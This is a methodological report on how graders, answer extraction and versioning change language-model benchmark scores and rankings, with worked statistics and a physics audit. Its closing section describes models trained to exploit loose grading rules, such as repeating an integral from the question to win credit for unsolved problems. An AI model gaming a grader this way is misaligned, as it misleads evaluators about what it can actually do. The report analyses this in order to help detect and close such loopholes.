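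*CESBench* (2026), a test of cryptographic engineering for connected devices, includes a blind check of this kind. One author rescored 251 responses from 11 models without seeing the model judge's scores or the models' names. Agreement with the judge was 0.87 on one kind of task and 0.78 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement. The differences between the author's scores and the judge's showed no trend with the models' scores, so the judge did not seem to favour stronger models. But with about 23 responses per model, the check was too small to show whether the judge scored one provider's models unfairly.

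The blinding is never complete, because a reader who knows the models well may recognise their style. The evaluator can't remove the formatting to prevent this, because the check tests how the grader handles formatting.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends reading correct, incorrect and unparsed cases separately before accepting a score. The false rejection rate then has to be calculated from the results, because it is not the same as the share of rejected answers that are correct. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 responses from each of two models.

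| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses the grader accepted | 860 | 820 |
| Responses the grader rejected | 140 | 180 |
| Wrong answers among 100 accepted responses | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answers among 100 rejected responses | 10 | 40 |
| Estimated correct answers in total | 865 | 884 |
| Estimated false rejection rate | 1.6% | 8.1% |

For model B, 99% of the 820 accepted answers and 40% of the 180 rejected ones are correct, about 812 + 72 = 884 in total. The grader therefore rejected 72 of 884 correct answers, or 8.1%, even though 40% of its rejections were mistakes. The 38.5% figure in *Checking the Checkers* is also a share of rejected answers, not of correct answers.

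Model A led by four points before the check and trails by about two after it. The check shows that the grader treats the two models differently, but it doesn't show that B is better. One error among 100 accepted responses is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. For B, that would mean roughly 45 wrong answers among those accepted, which alone could lower its corrected score by several points. It is worth reading accepted responses as well as rejected ones, even though rule-based graders rarely accept wrong answers, because the accepted group is usually much larger and a small error rate there matters just as much.

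### Rescoring the stored responses

A second grader for the stored responses should work differently from the first, because two similar graders are likely to make the same mistakes. If the first grader applies a set of rules, for example, the second could be a model judge. In another hypothetical example, two models answer the same 500 questions.

| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
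| First grader | 430 right (86.0%) | 415 right (83.0%) | +3.0 points |
| Second grader | 436 right (87.2%) | 441 right (88.2%) | −1.0 points |
| Verdicts that changed from wrong to right | 8 | 30 | |
| Verdicts that changed from right to wrong | 2 | 4 | |
| Change in score | +1.2 points | +5.2 points | −4.0 points |

*Inference for Reasoning Models* advises reporting gains and losses as well as the net change. A net gain of six answers could come from eight gains and two losses, as it does for model A, or from 60 gains and 54 losses, which would mean the graders disagreed on 114 of the 500 questions.

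Since the questions and responses are the same, the analysis should compare the verdicts question by question. An exact McNemar test, which Huang and Liu used to compare prompts, uses only the verdicts that changed. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if each change were equally likely to go either way. For model B, with 30 changes one way and four the other, the probability is about 0.000006. For model A it is 0.11, so A's small gain could easily be due to chance.

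These two tests don't directly compare the models. For that, the evaluator takes the change in A's verdict on each question (+1, 0 or −1), subtracts the change in B's, and averages the results. Here the average is −4.0 points. If no question changed for both models, its standard error is

√((44/500 − 0.04²)/500) = 1.3 points

where 44 is the total number of changed verdicts. The 95% interval runs from −6.6 to −1.4 points and excludes zero, so the choice of grader affects the two models differently. A paired bootstrap, which Mirzaei used, gives a similar interval without the formula. It redraws 500 questions at random thousands of times, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average each time.

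The ranking needs its own test. Suppose that under the first grader, A alone was right on 45 questions and B alone on 30, which gives a p-value of 0.11 on McNemar's test. Under the second grader, the counts are 25 and 30, and the p-value is 0.59. The two models changed order, but neither result was strong enough to establish which model is better. Someone can read the 44 responses whose verdicts changed to find out which grader is more accurate.

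In a larger comparison, some pairs of models will appear to differ by chance. Holm's correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The conclusions can therefore depend heavily on how many tests are corrected together. In Mirzaei's study of reasoning methods, ten of 36 comparisons were significant after correcting within each combination of model and benchmark, but only two after correcting across all 36.

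### What rescoring has changed in practice

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The benchmark's maintainers had announced a fix to the grading of banking tasks and published the scores before and after. The fix reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Ignoring ties, Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from −1 to 1, would be 1 − 2 × 4/136, or about 0.94. One model can move several places even when the rank correlation is that high, so the evaluator should publish both rankings.

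A second change to τ²-bench altered the grading criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. When Liu regraded four older files, 77 of 800 verdicts changed, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking. Both cases show how much a score can depend on the version of the grader, although neither concerns answer formatting.

A missing verdict can look like a wrong answer here too. On another leaderboard, a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on airline tasks. The grader ran only if a conversation ended in a certain way, which the general agent's did about half the time. The leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded those conversations under the same rules, the gap disappeared.

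Rescoring can also introduce errors. Liu regraded four telecom files with τ²-bench's own command, but the software misidentified the type of run, which lowered the scores by 59 to 82 points without any error message. It is therefore worth first checking that the original grader reproduces the published scores from the stored files.

Many rankings stay the same when the grader changes. *PANINI-DR* (2026) reports that when a second judge regraded 150 answers from each of five research systems, only one of the 750 verdicts changed. The leading system was already 24 questions ahead of the next, so this did not affect first place. However, both judges were versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so they could make the same mistakes. *MedEvoEval* (2026), a test of simulated medical consultations, used replacement judges from two other companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Both ranked four models in the same order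 as the original judge had, with two of Alibaba's own Qwen models last.

A high overall agreement rate is weaker evidence than an unchanged ranking. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes how the mathematics platform MathArena replaced a SymPy-based parser with a model judge in August 2026, because the parser had needed more and more manual corrections as the problems got harder. On responses to earlier versions of the benchmark, the new judge agreed with the correct label 99.65% of the time, but the paper doesn't break this figure down by provider. If ten models had contributed equally and all the errors fell on one of them, its score could be off by 3.5 points.

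### The physics audit

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a September 2026 audit led by Yale University researchers, shows how large grading errors can be for leading closed models. Of the six benchmarks it covers, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics consist mainly of exercises and exam-style problems. Experts wrote the questions for the other three: the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics), CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt (research-level challenges).

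For four of the benchmarks, the auditors started with questions on which the original grader had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers. The model had up to five attempts at each HLE-Physics and PHYBench question and one at each question from the other two benchmarks. Of 502 questions, 250 ended in rejection. Physics PhD students then labelled each rejection as a benchmark, grader or model error. If the question or reference answer was defective, they recorded a benchmark error regardless of the model's answer.

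| Benchmark | Rejections audited | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Most of the grader errors came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use rules to grade answers. UGPhysics, which adds a model judge to its rules, had only three errors.

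In one PHYBench problem, three identical balls touch each other on a smooth surface with a rope around them, and a fourth ball rests on top. The task is to find the tension *T* in the rope if each ball weighs *P*. GPT-5.6-Sol answered *T* = *P*/(3√6), and the reference was *T* = (√6/18)*P*. The two are equal, because multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives √6*P*/18. PHYBench's grader, which compares expressions by Expression Edit Distance, gave the answer zero out of 100. A working check for symbolic equivalence would have accepted it.

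In an even simpler case from PRISM-Physics, the grader rejected a model's response to a four-part problem about a diver, though its answers differed from the reference only in details such as writing *x*(*t*) instead of *x*, or ≈ instead of =. The reviewer noted, "The two responses are identical."

Two reviewers labelled 196 of the 250 cases and agreed on 71% of them. A third person settled the 56 disagreements. Of these, 34 were about whether the benchmark or the grader was wrong, and only 22 were about whether the model was at fault. The finding that most rejections were not the model's mistakes is therefore firmer than the exact split between benchmark and grader errors. The reviewers could also see an AI-written preliminary review, which may have influenced their labels. They read only rejected cases, so the audit does not measure how often the graders accepted wrong answers.

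### What happened to the rankings

The auditors then removed the defective questions from these four benchmarks, repaired most of those in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, and ran a new evaluation with a model judge. The table shows average accuracy before and after. Each score averages four attempts per question, except the earlier CritPt scores, which average five.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6-Sol |
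|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 46.5% → 89.9% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 11.3% → 87.8% | 7.5% → 84.8% | 13.0% → 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 86.5% → 90.9% | 78.3% → 87.8% | 83.0% → 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 41.0% → 64.9% | 47.0% → 75.6% | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 50.5% → 78.1% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 61.0% → 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 17.7% → 54.6% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 32.3% → 87.5% |

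On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol went from last to first, but it leads Gemini by only one correct answer. With four attempts at each of 87 questions, their scores correspond to 314 and 313 correct answers out of 348. The closing of the 20-point gap between them is more meaningful than the change in rank.

Removing questions can't explain that change on its own. Before the audit, the grader accepted 106 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 400 answers and 186 of Gemini's. Under those same grades, GPT-5.6-Sol would have scored at most 30.5% on the 87 remaining questions, even if none of its accepted answers were to the 13 deleted ones. Gemini would have scored at least 38.5%, even if all 52 of its answers to the deleted questions had been accepted.

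But the new evaluation generated new answers with the HLE system prompt and graded them with the HLE judge prompt, instead of rescoring the stored responses. So the system prompt changed along with the questions and the grader.

The audit also started only from GPT-5.6-Sol's rejected answers, so it could delete a defective question that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, but not one that only Gemini or Fable had failed. This may have helped GPT-5.6-Sol slightly, and even a slight bias could account for a lead of one answer.

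The auditors also did not count grader errors for each provider. All 40 errors on PHYBench involved answers from GPT-5.6-Sol. Its score rose by 64 points, compared with 43 for Gemini and 48 for Fable, so the old grader probably rejected more of its correct answers, most likely because GPT-5.6-Sol wrote expressions in forms further from the references, as in the rope problem. Confirming this would require grading all three models' stored answers to the same 87 questions with both graders and reading the disagreements blind.

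CMT-Benchmark shows that a ranking can change even when the grader stays the same. The auditors kept the same model judge and corrected only the questions and reference answers. Before the corrections, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is not in the table, led with 61.5%, one answer ahead of GPT-5.6-Sol. Afterwards it scored 84.2% and was third, behind GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable. An evaluator who sees a ranking change after an audit should check whether the reference answers changed. Stanford AI Lab's *fantastic bugs* also lists faulty questions and reference answers separately from grading issues, such as a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00".

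### The CritPt gap

CritPt is harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol on all 70 challenges. The auditors had enough experts to review only 56, and they measured 82.6% on those before repairing any. Because the wording had not changed, they attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, not to flawed questions.

The smaller set of challenges explains little of the gap. A score of 32.3% over five attempts at each of 70 challenges means 113 correct answers. Even if all 113 had been on the 56 audited challenges, the score on those would have been 40.4%, leaving a gap of 42 points.

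However, "differences in evaluation" covers more than the grader. CritPt's official answers are not public, so the auditors derived their own, with one reviewer for each challenge. If some of these differ from the official answers, a response could be right under one set and wrong under the other. The reviewers could use AI tools as long as they verified the results themselves, but an AI tool might make the same mistakes as the tested model. The responses also came from different runs. The official evaluation returns only an overall score, so the auditors couldn't see which answers it had rejected or count its grader errors. It is therefore unclear whether answer formatting accounts for much of the gap or almost none of it.

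Other evidence suggests that the original scores were too low, though it doesn't identify the cause. In *Is Physics Dead?*, Sous (2026), who co-wrote the audit paper, notes that the newer GPT-6 Astra did no better on CritPt than GPT-5.6-Sol, which scored 32%. The audit also cites a separate review by Anthropic, in which experts corrected 31 of the problem statements and Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%. That review used different corrections and a different judge from the audit, so their high scores aren't directly comparable.

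The benchmark's maintainers could settle the question by grading stored responses against the official answers with both graders and publishing each verdict. According to a headline on DoNews' *CritPt* page, a second version of the benchmark with 70 problems has been released, so new scores may not be comparable with either set of old scores.

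## Reporting the grader so that a score can be reproduced

Every choice described so far can change a score by several points, so other evaluators can't reproduce a score from the benchmark's name alone. They also need to know which of these choices the original evaluators made for the grader.

### One benchmark name, several scores

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the evaluation code. The leaderboard used lm-evaluation-harness, a toolkit from the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, while Meta had adapted code from the benchmark's creators. Stanford University's HELM toolkit contained a third version. Hugging Face ran all three on eight models, four of which appear in the table.

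| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B came first with the original code and with HELM, but Falcon-40B came first with the harness. The prompts differed only in details, such as whether "Choices:" came before the options, but the scoring differed more. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A to D and took the highest. HELM took the model's most probable next token, so a model got no credit if that token was some other word, even if it ranked the right letter above the other three. The harness compared the probabilities of the full text of the answers, which probably explains most of the gap.

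Hugging Face could find the cause because all three programs were public. Its post links to the code it ran and names the exact commits (saved states of the code) for HELM and the harness. Contributors later changed the harness to match the original code, so "MMLU, scored with the harness" can mean two different things depending on the date.

A user who tried to reproduce a leaderboard score in 2025 had less information to work with. In *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, the user described running NVIDIA's AceMath-1.5B-Instruct on the leaderboard's 1,324 MATH problems with the latest harness. The scores by subject ranged from 10.0% to 54.1% and combine to 29.6%. The user couldn't derive the leaderboard's figure from these scores and asked for the exact commit and command-line options. The person who replied only guessed that someone might have fixed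 a glitch.

The leaderboard's switch to Math-Verify in February 2025 is one possible cause, since AceMath models rose to the top of the mathematics ranking afterward. The prompt is another, since the user's output lists four worked examples while Hugging Face's account of the new grader mentions five. The output also gives the task version as 2, but the user didn't know which version had produced the leaderboard's score.

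### What to report, and why

The table lists what another evaluator needs, with a problem that each item prevents or helps to detect.

| Item | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | version or commit, questions used, method of averaging | corrected reference answers look like better models |
| Prompt | exact text, including the system prompt and examples | one model copies a label from an example that the other evaluator left out |
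| Model | snapshot, host, settings, token limit | a host cuts responses short, and the model gets the blame |
| Grader | package and version, or commit | two programs with the same name apply different rules |
| Dependencies | version of every library | a library update changes which answers parse |
| Extraction | order of the rules, and which match wins | one evaluator keeps the first match and another the last |
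| Fallback | verdict when extraction fails | guessing adds 20 points to one model and none to another |
| Normalisation and comparison | every rule in order, tolerances, time limits | `0.5` matches `\frac{1}{2}` in one program but not the other |
| Model judge | snapshot, full prompt, settings, which answers it sees | the judge changes between two runs |
| Parse rate | a figure for each model | readers take unread answers for wrong ones |
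| Stored outputs | every response, extracted answer and verdict | nobody can rescore the models or find the cause of a disagreement |

The method of averaging is easy to overlook. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that MMLU's official score is an average over all questions. Averaging the scores of its 57 subjects instead changes the result by several percentage points.

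The model that answers may also differ from the one the evaluator requested. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code passed some tasks meant for Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. The answer didn't show that this had happened. Claude Code noted it only in the logs, so evaluators had to search them to find out which model had done the work. Through the API, the same kind of request produced a refusal, which evaluators could count as a failure or retry on Opus 4.8. A refusal contains no final answer, so it would look like an extraction failure unless it had its own label.

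The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) is a useful example of how to report dependencies. It gives the random seed and the versions of the Torch and Transformers libraries behind its scores. It also explains that its researchers avoided vLLM, a popular program for running models, because the harness's developers had warned that scores vary with it and the researchers had seen this variation themselves.

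*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* warns that "We used math_verify" is ambiguous because it omits the extraction settings and whether the grader made one pass or two. The second pass added more than five points to the trained Qwen3-14B model's score.

Stored outputs can reveal problems that scores alone would not explain. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three models and compared the results with HELM's published outputs, question by question. On one benchmark, the same setup selected a different set of questions because the data-processing software now ordered the rows differently. On another, the published responses from the Pythia models were empty and scored zero, while the new responses contained text and scored slightly above zero.

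### An example record

The record below is invented, including the program, file names, commits and results. The scoring version number goes up whenever a change could alter a verdict.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | MATH-500, data commit `a81c3e0`; all 500 questions, one response each; score is the share of questions marked right |
| Prompt | `prompt_v3.txt`, which asks for the final answer in `\boxed{}`; no system prompt or examples |
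| Models | Model A, snapshot of 2 October 2026, from its provider's API; Model B, weights commit `5d07b2f`, run on our own machines |
| Settings | temperature 0.6; limit of 32,000 tokens; responses collected 3–5 November 2026 |
| Grader | `mathgrade` 1.2.0, commit `c40e9d7`, scoring version 4 |
| Dependencies | Math-Verify 0.9.0; all other versions in `requirements.lock` |
| Extraction | after the thinking part: (1) last complete box; (2) text after the last "Answer:"; (3) the whole reply, if under 20 characters |
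| Fallback | mark wrong; label as unreadable, truncated or refused |
| Normalisation | the 14 rules in `rules.py`, in the order listed there |
| Comparison | text first, then Math-Verify with the reference answer passed first; whole numbers must match exactly; relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶ for decimals; five-second limit, after which the answer goes to the judge |
| Judge | Model J, snapshot of 30 September 2026, `judge_v2.txt`, temperature 0; sees the question, the reference and every extracted answer that the rules did not accept |
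| Parse rate | Model A: 496 of 500 (99.2%); Model B: 465 of 500 (93.0%) |
| Score | Model A: 431 of 500 (86.2%); Model B: 402 of 500 (80.4%) |
| Outputs | `outputs.jsonl`, 1,000 responses, each with its extracted answer, verdict and deciding rule; checksum in `outputs.sha256` |

The files named in the record need to be public too, because "14 rules" means little without the rules themselves.

A reader can use the parse rates to see how much better extraction might matter. If the fallback marks unreadable responses wrong, a model with score *s* and parse rate *p* would score between

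*s* and *s* + (1 − *p*)

with an extractor that read every response and left the other verdicts unchanged. That range is 86.2% to 87.0% for model A and 80.4% to 87.4% for model B. A leads by almost six points, but the record itself shows that the order could change. The range doesn't cover answers that the grader extracted or compared incorrectly, so a parse rate of 100% would not prove the score right.

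Evaluators can also store this information in a machine-readable form. The *Every Eval Ever* format puts each run in one JSON document. It requires the name and version of the evaluation software, has fields for a judge's model and prompt, and can link to a file of individual responses. Unknown settings are left out rather than filled in with defaults. A free-form field could hold the extraction rules and fallback.

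### When a rule changes

Even a well-tested grader will eventually need a new rule. The evaluator should then give the grader a new version number, rescore every model from the stored outputs, and publish the new scores beside the old ones.

Readers may not be able to tell from a single version number whether scores are still comparable. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends version numbers such as 1.0.0, where the first part marks significant design changes, the second additions or adjustments, and the third bug fixes. But a bug fix in a grader can change scores more than a redesign does, even though it changes only the third part of the number.

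Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 tasks for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, handles this better. Under its *Task Versioning*, each task has a version such as 3-A. The number goes up when results may no longer be comparable, for instance after a change to the scoring, prompt or data, or a bug fix that affects results. The letter changes when people have to run the task differently. Each new version needs a changelog entry.

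The package containing these tasks has a version number separate from the tasks' own. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* counts a fix to a scorer as a patch, the smallest kind of package update. Someone who looked only at the package version could miss a change that made old and new scores incomparable, so a report should state both the package version and the task version.

EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness has a similar split. According to its *Task Configuration Reference*, contributors should raise a task's version after any breaking change and document the change. But tasks also rely on shared code, and according to the *Migration Guide*, version 0.5 of the package replaced the way it processes scores. Although the guide doesn't mention any changes in scores, a task at version 2 now runs through different code than it did under version 0.4 of the package.

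Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* describes two ways to compare models after a version change: rerunning the old models on the new version, or running the new models on the old one. In its illustrative example, GPT-4o scores 90.9% on version 3 of a machine-learning task and GPT-5 scores 95.5% on version 4, which allows more time. With the extra time, GPT-4o scores 92.0%, and the gap shrinks from 4.6 points to 3.5. The individual scores have standard errors of 4.4 to 6.1 points, so either gap could be noise.

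Both methods require new responses, which can be expensive. New responses are necessary when the prompt or time limit changes, because the models might answer differently. If only the grader changes, the evaluator can rescore the stored outputs instead, even for closed models that their providers have since withdrawn.

Suppose the evaluator in the invented record finds that model B often writes `**Answer**: 12`, which the grader can't parse. The evaluator adds a rule that accepts this form and changes the scoring version from 4 to 5.

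| Model | Parse rate, version 4 | Parse rate, version 5 | Score, version 4 | Score, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99.2% | 99.4% | 86.2% | 86.4% |
| Model B | 93.0% | 99.0% | 80.4% | 85.6% |
| Model C (outputs not kept) | 97.0% | unknown | 78.0% | not comparable |

The rule recovers 26 correct answers from model B and one from model A. Rescoring only model B would have been unfair, even though it produced most of the affected answers. Model C keeps its old score, but it can't be ranked under version 5 until someone runs it again.

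The old scores should stay visible because other people may have quoted them. If 80.4% disappeared, a reader who found it in another paper might think model B had improved. Batzner and colleagues' database never edits an accepted record and handles errors through separate corrections and retractions. A changelog is also needed, because extraction rules can change without announcement, as happened between MMMU and MMMU-Pro.

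### Existing standards and current practice

Existing guidance covers most of this record, though no single document covers all of it. Biderman and colleagues, who develop EleutherAI's harness, recommend publishing the exact evaluation code, the prompts, the generation settings and the rules for extracting answers. They say publishing the full prompt is necessary but not sufficient, and in 2024 they called for common reporting standards.

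*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a standard for ten multiple-choice benchmarks, partly because published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, did not agree. Llama 3 8B led Llama 2 13B by less than a point on the Open LLM Leaderboard (60.2% to 59.4%), but by 11 points in Meta's model card for Llama 3 (78.6% to 67.6%). OLMES specifies the prompts, the worked examples, the treatment of probabilities and the random seed for choosing questions. However, it is designed for base models and scores answers by their probabilities, so it offers little guidance on answer wrappers or fallbacks.

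Government guidance is newer. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running evaluations and reporting results. The international network, whose members include the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, built on that draft in the document it published in July.

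The document says evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, though prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. It also says they should record the model version, host, code commit, prompts and scoring configuration, and keep logs of both the tested model and the judge. The document doesn't list the extraction order and fallback separately, so the scoring configuration would have to include them.

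*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in a public database and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the evaluation. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For most benchmarks these were the only two settings required, so a result could count as complete without naming its grader.

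For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and independent evaluators had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the required settings, while the independent evaluators' entries contained 16.6% on average. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because a setting described only in the text of a paper or system card might not reach the database. Batzner and colleagues found that the host was unknown or missing in 98% of their records, but many of those came from papers, which programs can't read reliably.

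Readers sometimes have to infer a developer's method from its scores. Biderman and colleagues tried two common prompt styles on ARC-Challenge and found that only one gave results consistent with those published for Mistral's Mixtral and Meta's Llama 2. They concluded that both companies had probably used that style, although they found no mention of it in the technical reports.

Companies can disclose more without opening their internal systems. Biderman and colleagues cite OpenAI's public simple-evals code as proof that a company can separate its evaluation code from the rest of its software. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and added a dated changelog two days later. The changelog corrected the model's name in several figures and the effort setting behind one benchmark result. A similar changelog could record changes to a grader.

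This evidence doesn't show how fully the late-2026 system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe their graders, but a reader can check any card against the items above. If a card doesn't identify the grader, a difference of a few points between its score and an outside evaluator's is weak evidence about the model.

### When the outputs can't be public

Stored outputs can reveal more than the questions alone, because a response often repeats the question and then solves it. A file of correct responses is therefore close to ready-made training data. Even if the questions and reasoning are removed, the extracted answers marked correct still reveal the reference answers.

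*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's department for innovation and industry (ISED), argues that evaluators should withhold a large proportion of their test questions to limit this kind of leakage. It suggests describing how the dataset was made and, where possible, publishing artificial examples. It also distinguishes between what evaluators share with the public, with trusted bodies such as governments, and with the model's developer.

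An evaluator who keeps the benchmark questions private can still publish the grader's code and full record. The evaluator can also publish about 50 questions of the same kind, with several models' responses and the grader's verdicts, so that others can check whether their copy of the grader gives the same results. These questions should include answer types that are hard to grade, because whole-number answers alone would test very little of the grader.

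For the private questions, the evaluator can publish each model's verdicts under anonymous question numbers, with the rule that decided each one. That is enough to compare two models question by question without revealing any text. CritPt's official evaluation doesn't provide this information.

An outside auditor with access to the private file could then read a sample of the responses, or run a second grader on all of them and publish how many verdicts changed. A public checksum of the whole file lets the auditor confirm that nobody has altered the file since the checksum was published. Publishing a separate checksum for each short answer would be unsafe, because anyone could recover numeric answers by computing the checksum of every whole number up to a million and looking for a match.

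Some evaluations keep their data private from the start. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle images and text. Outsiders can't check the grader's decisions in such evaluations, so the operator has more reason to publish the grading rules and the results of human checks.

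### Effort, and training to the rules

Filling in a long form for every score takes time, and Reuel and colleagues note that such manual documentation has never been widely adopted. The evaluation software should therefore write most of the record, since it already has the settings, package versions and verdicts. Storing the responses is cheap, since 5,000-token responses from ten models to 500 questions total 25 million tokens, or roughly 100 megabytes of text. Generating them again costs far more. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

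The international network does not say which items an evaluator with few resources should prioritize. The best candidates are the exact prompt, the model version and host, the grader's commit and the raw responses, because nobody can reliably reconstruct these later. Someone else can work out the parse rates and extraction rules from the responses and the grader's code.

Publishing the grading rules also lets developers train models to fit them. Biderman and colleagues report that people fine-tuned models to match the Open LLM Leaderboard's format, including the separators used in particular versions of the harness. Whether such training distorts a score depends on which grading error it changes. Learning the expected wrapper lowers the false rejection rate, which brings the score closer to the model's true accuracy and misleads readers only if they attribute the increase to better mathematics.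 Learning to exploit a loose rule, for instance by repeating an integral from the question instead of evaluating it, raises the false acceptance rate, so the model gets credit for problems it hasn't solved.

Keeping the grading rules secret does little to stop models from learning to exploit them. The prompt already shows developers which wrapper to use, and a model could learn the same tricks by training against a similar public grader. Publishing the rules lets outsiders look for loopholes too. Once the evaluator closes one, rescoring the stored outputs removes any credit models gained from it.
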